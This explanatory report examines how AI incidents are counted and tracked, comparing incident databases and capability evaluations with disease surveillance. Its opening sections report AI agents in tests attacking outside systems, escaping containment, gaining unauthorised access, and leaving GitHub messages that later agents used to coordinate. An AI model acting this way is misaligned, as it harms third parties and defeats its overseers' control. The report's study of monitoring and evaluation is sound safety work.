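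AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later experiment in which OpenAI's model carried out similar attacks, but in a fully simulated environment with no outsider involved. This would not count as an incident under any of the four definitions, and it shouldn't, because it is a test result. But the model's behaviour was much the same as in July. A count of real incidents therefore depends on how well testers contain their models as well as on how the models behave.

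### One incident or nineteen?

Sidhu and colleagues list three open questions about counting AI incidents: when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or separate deployments.

AISI's test could be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. AISI listed the 19 actions but said they "were not separate incidents". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of 43 runs because it covers only Mythos 5. The tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

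Some of the runs were also linked. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. When illnesses are linked, epidemiologists count each patient as a case and the whole cluster as one outbreak, and they can publish both numbers. If each run is a case, AISI's test produced ten cases and one outbreak.

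It is harder to decide how to count incidents that are linked by a shared cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated model to the internet. Counted by cause, they might be one incident. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against grouping too broadly. He says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together the 2026 testing incidents even though they involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while AISI had enabled internet access on purpose.

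Anthropic's total also depended on how thoroughly it searched. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed, and then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The larger search found no others of "similar or worse severity", which is reassuring, although a lower threshold might have added more incidents to the total.

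For products with millions of users, the method of counting can change the number of cases by orders of magnitude. Suppose people have 50 million conversations a day with a hypothetical chatbot, and a fault makes it give dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000. The company fixes the fault after 30 days.

| What is counted | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | – | 1 |
| Conversations with dangerous advice | 1.5 billion ÷ 100,000 | 15,000 |
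| Users who follow the advice | 2% of 15,000 | 300 |
| Users injured | 10% of 300 | 30 |

An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the list of faults. A health department needs the 30 injuries, and anyone comparing this chatbot with another needs the injury rate, which is one per 50 million conversations. If use doubled, the number of injuries would double too, but there would still be only one fault.

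Whether officials count injuries from the same fault as one incident or many can also decide whether a law applies. Suppose a state required a report when one incident injured more than 50 people, and an unfixed software fault injured one more user each day. The fault would pass the threshold in its eighth week if officials pooled the injuries, but would never pass it if they counted each injury as a separate incident. For harms of this kind, a sensible rule would be to pool injuries that share a fault and record the number of people hurt.

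The start and end of an incident need similar rules. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for the end date but doesn't define it, so it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A user injured by bad advice may still be ill months after the fix, so a report should give both dates. It should also give separate dates for when the fault entered the product and when it first hurt someone, so that readers can tell how long detection took.

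The SARS response offers a partial model for handling recurrences. The CDC took a place off its list of affected areas after 30 days without a new case. Similarly, a regulator could close an AI incident once the company had tested the repaired system for a fixed period and found no repeat. A later failure would count as a new incident. The length of that period would be somewhat arbitrary, because a software fault has no incubation period.

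### What a graded definition might look like

After the 2003 outbreak, the CDC adopted two grades of SARS case. A "SARS report under investigation" required only suggestive symptoms or exposure, so that few cases would be missed. "SARS-CoV disease" required stronger evidence, such as a laboratory result. AI incident reporting could also grade cases by the strength of the evidence.

The table is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. It has separate criteria for two hazards because health departments define cases disease by disease. Doing the same for AI is also the best reply to the objection that AI incidents have no common cause, because cases of an agent attacking an outside system have much more in common than AI incidents in general.

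| Grade | Agent attacks an outside system | Chatbot encourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | A credible report that an AI agent was involved | A report from a user, relative or doctor that links conversations to self-harm |
| Probable | The target's records show the attack and point to an AI agent | Transcripts show encouragement, and an injury followed soon afterwards |
| Confirmed | The agent's logs match the target's records and identify the model, and an outside investigator has checked both | The company's logs match the transcripts, and an independent clinical review finds that the chatbot contributed |
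| Discarded | Records show that no AI agent was responsible | Original logs show that the chatbot gave no encouragement |

The grades describe how strong the evidence is, so each case would need a separate label for harm or near miss. AISI's test would be at least a probable near miss. It would become a confirmed one if METR, which is reviewing the transcripts, agreed with AISI's account. Hugging Face could have filed a probable case in July without knowing whose model had attacked it.

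The lowest grade, suspected cases, must include reports from ordinary people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many suspected cases would turn out to be wrong, as they did with SARS, so the confirmed total should exclude them. Cases with missing logs would also need their own category, because classifying them as discarded would reward a company for deleting the evidence.

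Chatbot cases would often remain "probable". Investigators could ask the model the same questions again, but its answers vary between attempts, and the company may have replaced the version involved. Confirming a case of either hazard also requires logs that usually only the company or the tester holds. A database that relies on news reports could collect many suspected cases and some probable ones, but it could seldom confirm any without the company's or tester's help.

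## Can news-based incident databases show whether AI harm is rising?

Most of what the public knows about AI harm comes from the news, and recorded cases are growing fast. The AI Incident Database counted fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited by Globaïa. Our World in Data charts the same series in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* and notes that the counts for past years keep changing.

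Rising counts in a news-based database cannot show on their own that AI is becoming more dangerous, though it may be. Counts also rise when more people use AI or when journalists and editors look harder for failures. These databases are much better at showing that a particular kind of harm has happened at all.

### How the databases collect incidents

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors send in stories they happen to have read. Human editors decide what qualifies and group articles about the same event under one number.

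The database's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added in the preceding three months, some of them about events several years old. At least 15 of the 148, or a tenth, concern Kosovo. Atherton, an editor at the database, had seen reports of fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. His search improved the record, but it also made AI harm look unusually common in Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

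The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. If the articles about an event point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

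OECD figures show that the monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, nearly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from how the two define and group events. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to become a separate entry. A lawsuit over a death can therefore appear as a new incident months later.

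The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning software with language models in November 2024, and it has been relabelling earlier entries since then. A jump or dip around that date could come from the change in software.

According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison allows for the growth of AI journalism, but the amount of news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' share prices, the incident share would fall even if AI caused just as much harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, has the same limitation. It sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of coverage while others shrink or come and go, which is useful evidence about what journalists cover.

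The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database has had a $100,000 maintenance grant from Open Philanthropy and other support, but *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs. In November 2025 alone, visitors downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

McGregor doubts that charitable foundations are a good source of money for routine maintenance, which ProMED also had trouble funding. He is instead seeking sponsorship from companies that sell risk and compliance services, and offers them early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". Such companies benefit when AI looks risky. There is no sign that sponsors have influenced which incidents the editors accept, but a database whose counts appear in the press should keep sponsorship well separated from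 the selection of incidents.

### Three numbers behind every count

Any count of reports is the product of three numbers:

reports = exposure × harm rate × chance that a harm gets reported

Suppose that in one year, reports about a chatbot triple, its use quadruples, and each harm becomes 1.5 times as likely to reach a database. The rate of harm per use has then halved, because 3 ÷ (4 × 1.5) = 0.5. The table works through this example with invented figures.

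| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 10 million | 40 million | ×4 |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 | ×0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | ×2 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 15% | ×1.5 |
| Reports | 100 | 300 | ×3 |

The risk of harm per use has halved, but the number of people hurt has doubled, so whether harm is rising depends on which one we mean.

The company knows how much people use its chatbot, even if it keeps the figure private, but nobody knows what share of harms is reported, because that would require counting harms that left no record. An analyst who wrongly assumed that this share had stayed at 10% would estimate 3,000 harms in the second year and conclude that the rate had fallen by only a quarter.

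As with disease reports, a database that captures only a small share of incidents can still show the trend accurately if that share stays constant. Atherton's search in Kosovo and the OECD's new software are reasons to doubt that it does.

### Sorting AI harms into phases

In February 2026 Atherton published an earlier roundup of 108 new entries, declaring that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues use this example to show how much the public wants such declarations and how careful the people making them should be. Some of the most detailed criticism of the database's counts thus comes from its founder, McGregor, who is one of Abraham's co-authors.

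They propose identifying which phase a type of harm is in, rather than trying to measure risk exactly. Health agencies took this approach with COVID-19 when their case counts were unreliable. They define six phases for AI harm.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, at a very low rate |
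| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

A harm can also return to an earlier stage, for instance if a safeguard stops working. A government might only monitor a rare harm, but send investigators when a harm is growing rapidly.

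Before assigning a phase, Abraham and colleagues try to correct the counts in three ways. The first, which epidemiologists call "nowcasting", corrects for delay. Recent months look quieter than they were because some reports have not arrived yet. If a fifth of reports usually arrive within a month, two reports this month imply an eventual total of about ten.

They also divide the counts by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and adjust for media attention using the number of Google searches on a topic. Simple rules then assign a phase to each month or period, based on how far the adjusted figure is from its average and whether it is rising.

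### The test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based incident data against official records. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to declare their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles from the AI Incident Database with the state's collision reports.

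They found almost no relationship. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that shows the database accounted for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

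Abraham and colleagues then assigned phases to each series separately and measured their agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. Suppose two people label 100 days as "busy" or "quiet", and each picks 90 quiet days at random. They will agree on about 82 days without knowing anything. Kappa removes this effect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

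A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The database and the state's records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%:

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Abraham and colleagues say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. An error of that size is unlikely to have made good agreement look poor.

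The test limited matches in two other ways. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules label such months "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the remaining 39 months. The rules also could never assign either of the "rare" phases to the database's series, because it averaged only 0.6 incidents a month and even a single incident was above average.

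The two sources also count different things. The database's 75 incidents include Teslas with a human driver supervising, events outside California, and a 2017 case about the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. The poor agreement therefore does not prove that news coverage is useless for tracking crashes, but it does show that the database's count, as it stands, should not be used as a crash count.

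The two records diverge most clearly for the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations after one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged the person 20 feet. Its collisions in the state's records then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the measure of risk rose after the suspension because journalists were writing more about self-driving cars, though the increase was not statistically significant.

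Mileage data would help, but they cover only December 2020 to November 2024. In that period the database listed 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate drifted down while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. However, the evidence for a decline is weak (p = 0.274), and the rate includes some incidents outside California but only miles driven within it.

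### What expert reading added

Since the statistics had failed, Abraham and colleagues asked whether a knowledgeable person could do better by reading the database's reports. They set aside the Tesla cases and looked for signs of companies starting or stopping services. They picked out three turning points:

- February 2016, when the database has its earliest incident involving a Waymo car in California
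- June 2022, when a Cruise car was in a crash in San Francisco that injured several people
- October 2023, when Cruise left the market

In the summary of the conference version, Abraham and colleagues write that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

That description is generous, because the readers were members of the research team, not an outside panel, and knew how the industry had developed. The paper scores the statistical method against the state's data but does not score the team's reading the same way. The 2016 date falls before the comparison period. The changes the software found in the state's records nearest to the two Cruise dates came six months and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023.

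A more basic problem is that the reading rested on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so any change in incidents comes from the number of miles driven. This may well be true of self-driving cars, but it assumes an answer to the question of whether the harm rate is rising. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the method found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A fairer test would be to have specialists who had never seen the collision data assign a phase to each month from the news reports, then recalculate kappa.

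### When did deepfakes become endemic?

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No regulator counts deepfakes, so they had nothing to check their results against. To estimate exposure, they added up the stars that GitHub users had given eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools, giving older stars less weight. They then modelled the expected number of incidents each month from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. They treated any excess over the expected number as a signal of risk.

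Change-detection software found an abrupt shift in March 2022. For the next 43 months the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean and never returned to its earlier level. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfakes moved from a dormant state to "endemic and unmitigated" without a visible outbreak in between. Raw counts did not surge until 2023, so on this account the corrected data gave about a year's warning.

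The March 2022 date for the break is much less certain than it sounds. Checks in the paper's appendix put the break in September 2021 or February 2022, depending on how quickly the weight given to older stars declines. When the analysis allowed for more breaks, the high-risk period began in January 2023, which would leave no early warning. The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix describes Roop as the tool that set off a viral boom in 2023.

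Stars are also a weak measure of use, because a star does not show whether anyone went on to make a deepfake. Using stars to adjust the risk matters most at the end of the series. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period. But the tools had collected so many stars by then that the adjusted risk was close to average, and one version of the analysis even labels those months "rare and mitigated".

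The safest conclusion is that reports of deepfakes rose sometime between late 2021 and early 2023 and stayed higher. Even knowing exactly when such a phase began and ended would be of limited use unless someone could act on it, and a fleet of robotaxis is far easier to halt than software that thousands of people have already copied.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise monitoring question instead of trying to assign a phase to a whole category of harm. The question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and what period is covered. It takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have this exposure], how many [harmful events] per [year]?"

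The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as official crash reports do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources. News databases supply a minimum, since the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number recorded.
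3. Experts estimate a plausible range.
4. The analyst gives no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The directions of the two trends determine one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The label "mitigating" is slightly misleading because total harm can still grow. The invented chatbot above would get this label even though it harmed twice as many people. If either trend is too uncertain, the label is "unclassifiable".

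### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main worked example, Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025. They count either response as a harmful event, whether or not the user was later injured.

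A search of the OECD's news-based incident monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Removing these left 1 individual case for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Two of the 12 described large-scale harm, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. As a result, the estimated number of harmful conversations behind the 2025 entries was between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with 2 for 2024.

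For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used company figures. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that chatbots had about 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. By applying OpenAI's percentage to all chatbots at both dates, they estimated that the number of users having such conversations each week rose from about 51,000 to 365,000.

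OpenAI had also published tests of how often its models gave an undesired reply in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues used the results to estimate that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gives the totals below.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
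| Conversations with an undesired reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | ×0.55 |

The result is "mitigating" because chatbots gave more bad replies in total, but each conversation was less likely to contain one. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give this result a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

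The method states its assumptions clearly, so it is easy to see how much the result depends on one company. The method holds the 0.15% constant, so exposure rises only because the number of users grows. The improvement in the harm rate is based entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace.

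The news databases hardly affected the answer because they had supplied a handful of individual cases, while the estimates ran into the millions. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using surveys and data from the companies for harms like this one, which are too private or too common to make the news.

They got a firmer answer about self-driving cars from official records. Federal crash reports that met their definition rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that mileage grew faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. This time "mitigating" gets a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage is the weak point, because they extrapolated it partly from milestones Waymo had announced.

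They declined to classify three other harms: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For the scams, the AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for 2025, which might represent between 23 and 970,166 victims. Nobody knows how many scam videos people see, either. Abraham and colleagues did assign deepfakes a phase using the same database, although they looked at deepfakes of every kind. Declining to answer seems the sounder choice for judging whether the harm rate is rising.

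### Estimating what two lists have missed

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists, a method known as capture-recapture. Suppose a hospital lists 60 patients with a disease, a laboratory lists 50, and 30 people are on both lists. The laboratory found 30 of the hospital's 60 patients, or half. If it also found half of all patients, its 50 names are half the total, which must be 100:

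total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different people, so about 20 are missing from both.

It is tempting to do the same with the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. But the calculation works only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other, and both databases depend on the news. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur and newspapers cover 100 of them. One database picks up 60 of the 100 at random and the other picks up 70, so about 42 will be in both:

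(60 × 70) ÷ 42 = 100

The method has correctly estimated the number of incidents in the newspapers but missed the other 900. With real databases, the estimate would probably be even lower, because both databases are especially likely to pick up the most dramatic stories, which increases their overlap.

Failing to match records of the same incident has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. The OECD's monitor often splits one event into several entries, and the two databases give the same event different titles. If an analyst recognised only 21 of the 42 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 200, which would be closer to the truth only because one error happened to offset the other.

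Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by McCarty and colleagues on capture-recapture but do not apply the method to the databases, which they think draw on substantially overlapping sources. A second list would be more useful if it came from people who do not rely on journalists. For example, emergency doctors could record whether patients who had harmed themselves had first discussed self-harm with a chatbot, and researchers could check how many of those patients had also appeared in the news. The total would still leave out people who never went to hospital and were unlikely to make the news.

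### What ProMED has that these databases lack

ProMED would also be a poor source for trends. Its successes came from spotting something new, which can take only one good message. The AI databases can do this too. For example, one well-documented report is enough to establish that a robotaxi can drive into a flooded road, as a Waymo car reportedly did in San Antonio in April 2026.

ProMED's best reports, though, did not have to wait for a journalist. Its report on MERS, for example, came directly from the hospital virologist, Ali Mohamed Zaki. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous submissions, legal filings and social media posts, but it mostly receives published news. The OECD's monitor takes only news for now, although the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

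ProMED's readers could also act on that report, because some of them had a patient to test. Someone who reads that a chatbot encouraged a stranger to self-harm cannot easily find out whether the chatbot has done the same to others. The databases have no organization like WHO to seek verification for them.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would fill some of these gaps by sharing their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He now advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, because they already have long experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities.

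ProMED's requests for information would be easy to copy in the meantime. An editor who received three similar complaints about a chatbot could publish a request before any newspaper ran the story, asking doctors, users and the company's staff what they had seen.

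## Can tests of AI capabilities give early warning?

Incident databases record harms only after they happen. Capability evaluations are supposed to reveal dangers beforehand, and in 2026 they have had some success. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had taken over a small simulated company network. About three months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But testers are struggling to keep up. AISI spent five months building a much harder network, and two new models beat it in the first tests.

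The closest practice in public health is influenza monitoring, where laboratories assess animal viruses before they can spread among people.

### How laboratories score a flu virus

When a sentinel clinic swabs a patient with flu symptoms, a public health laboratory identifies the virus. National laboratories then send a selection of viruses, including any unusual ones, to a few specialist centres, which sequence them and check how well existing vaccines and drugs work against them. WHO has coordinated this network since 1952, and it now includes about 150 laboratories in some 130 countries. Twice a year, its experts recommend strains for the seasonal vaccine. They also choose which animal viruses should have seed strains prepared, so that manufacturers could start making a vaccine sooner in a pandemic.

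Birds and pigs carry far more flu viruses than anyone could prepare for. After the 2009 pandemic, the CDC built its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool to help decide which ones deserve attention. Experts score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The virus | Genetic changes; binding to cells in human airways; spread between laboratory animals; response to antiviral drugs |
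| People | Existing immunity; severity of disease; match with available vaccine strains |
| Animals and exposure | Geographical range; animal species infected; number of human infections |

The tool combines these points into two scores, one for how likely the virus is to start spreading easily between people and one for how much harm it would do if it did. The CDC ranked the criteria separately for each score, with human infections at the top for the first and severity of disease at the top for the second. The top-ranked criterion carries about 29% of the weight and the lowest 1%, so two extra points on the top criterion raise the score by about 0.6, while two extra points on the lowest raise it by 0.02.

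In May 2017 the CDC scored a strain of H7N9 bird flu from a patient in Hong Kong at 6.5 for emergence and 7.5 for impact. China was having its worst season of the virus, with about 760 human infections. Roughly four in ten people with confirmed infections since 2013 had died, and hardly anyone was immune, but the virus had never spread steadily from person to person. That September China began vaccinating poultry nationwide, and only a handful of people caught H7N9 the following season.

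No H7N9 pandemic followed, but that doesn't show that the score of 6.5 was too high. The score is not a probability, and the CDC presents the tool as a way to compare viruses, not to predict the next pandemic. Vaccinating poultry also removed most of the virus's opportunities to infect people. The tool can assess only viruses that somebody has found, and the ancestors of the 2009 pandemic virus had apparently circulated in pigs for years without anyone sampling them.

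### What AI testers look for

Developers test their own models before release, and AISI and the research organisation METR test some of them with whatever access the developer allows. The tests mainly measure how well a model can hack, help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and automate AI research.

Developers usually decide what happens next under their own rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the first threshold but not the second. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with safeguards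 that block certain tasks in biology and hacking, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users.

As in the scoring of flu viruses, experts turn several kinds of evidence into a judgement that guides precautions. Unlike the CDC, however, an AI developer has a commercial interest in what it assesses. It sets the threshold, judges whether its own product has crossed it, and chooses the response. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new weapons and automated AI research.

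METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is more general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. Researchers time people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to the model. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and find where it crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

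### How much warning the tests gave

AISI's first network, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak defences. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

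| Simulated network | What made it difficult | First models to beat it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 linked steps, but weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Includes industrial control systems | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong security and no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs |

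The April result was a useful warning. AISI concluded that such a model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access, and urged organisations to install security updates and restrict access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Partial results had also shown progress before any model finished. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

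Zero Energy gave much less warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its two successors succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and that its fastest run took a little over five hours. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

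AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. They do support OpenAI's judgment that both models reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety rules. Constantin also reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model soon afterwards, and the public warning came about two weeks after the release, when AISI published the result.

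GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test, but it was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach in July. The other, an unreleased prototype, did most of the work. A warning triggered only when a model beat Zero Energy would therefore have come too late.

METR's figures give a longer view. In March 2025 the leading time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's original estimate in March 2025 was a doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend for 20 months gives:

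1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

The early trend correctly pointed to exponential growth, but it projected a time horizon only about a quarter as long as the one METR later measured. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks.

Checks by outsiders also suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make an individual horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to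 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

It is less clear how well these tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. A government that relied on time horizons alone could prepare for some dangers too early and others too late.

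### Running out of hard tests

A test cannot measure how far a model's abilities exceed the test's hardest task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reported in February that even its expanded set of tasks was "nearly saturated". In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

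Harder tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of timing two specialists on each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

That could easily cost more than a million dollars before counting the work of designing the tasks. Time is an even tighter limit. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6 times in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy. Testers therefore have to design tests for models that do not yet exist. Flu laboratories can use the same kinds of experiment for years because new viruses are not reliably more capable than earlier ones.

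### A model of late detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically what happens when testing falls behind. It places every danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples, and estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test has revealed.

Tests for abilities the system lacks always come back negative, so the model has no false alarms, and the estimate can never be too high. It can be too low, because a test may miss an ability the system has. How often that happens depends on the detection rate, which can differ along the scale. If the rate is constant, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a system crossing a threshold is:

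chance of missing it = exp(−rate × distance past the threshold)

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the danger rises by one level in each period. With a detection rate of 2, testers take half a period on average to notice that the danger has crossed the threshold. With a rate of 0.5, they take about 1.5 periods, and there is an 8% chance that they still haven't noticed when the danger reaches 10.

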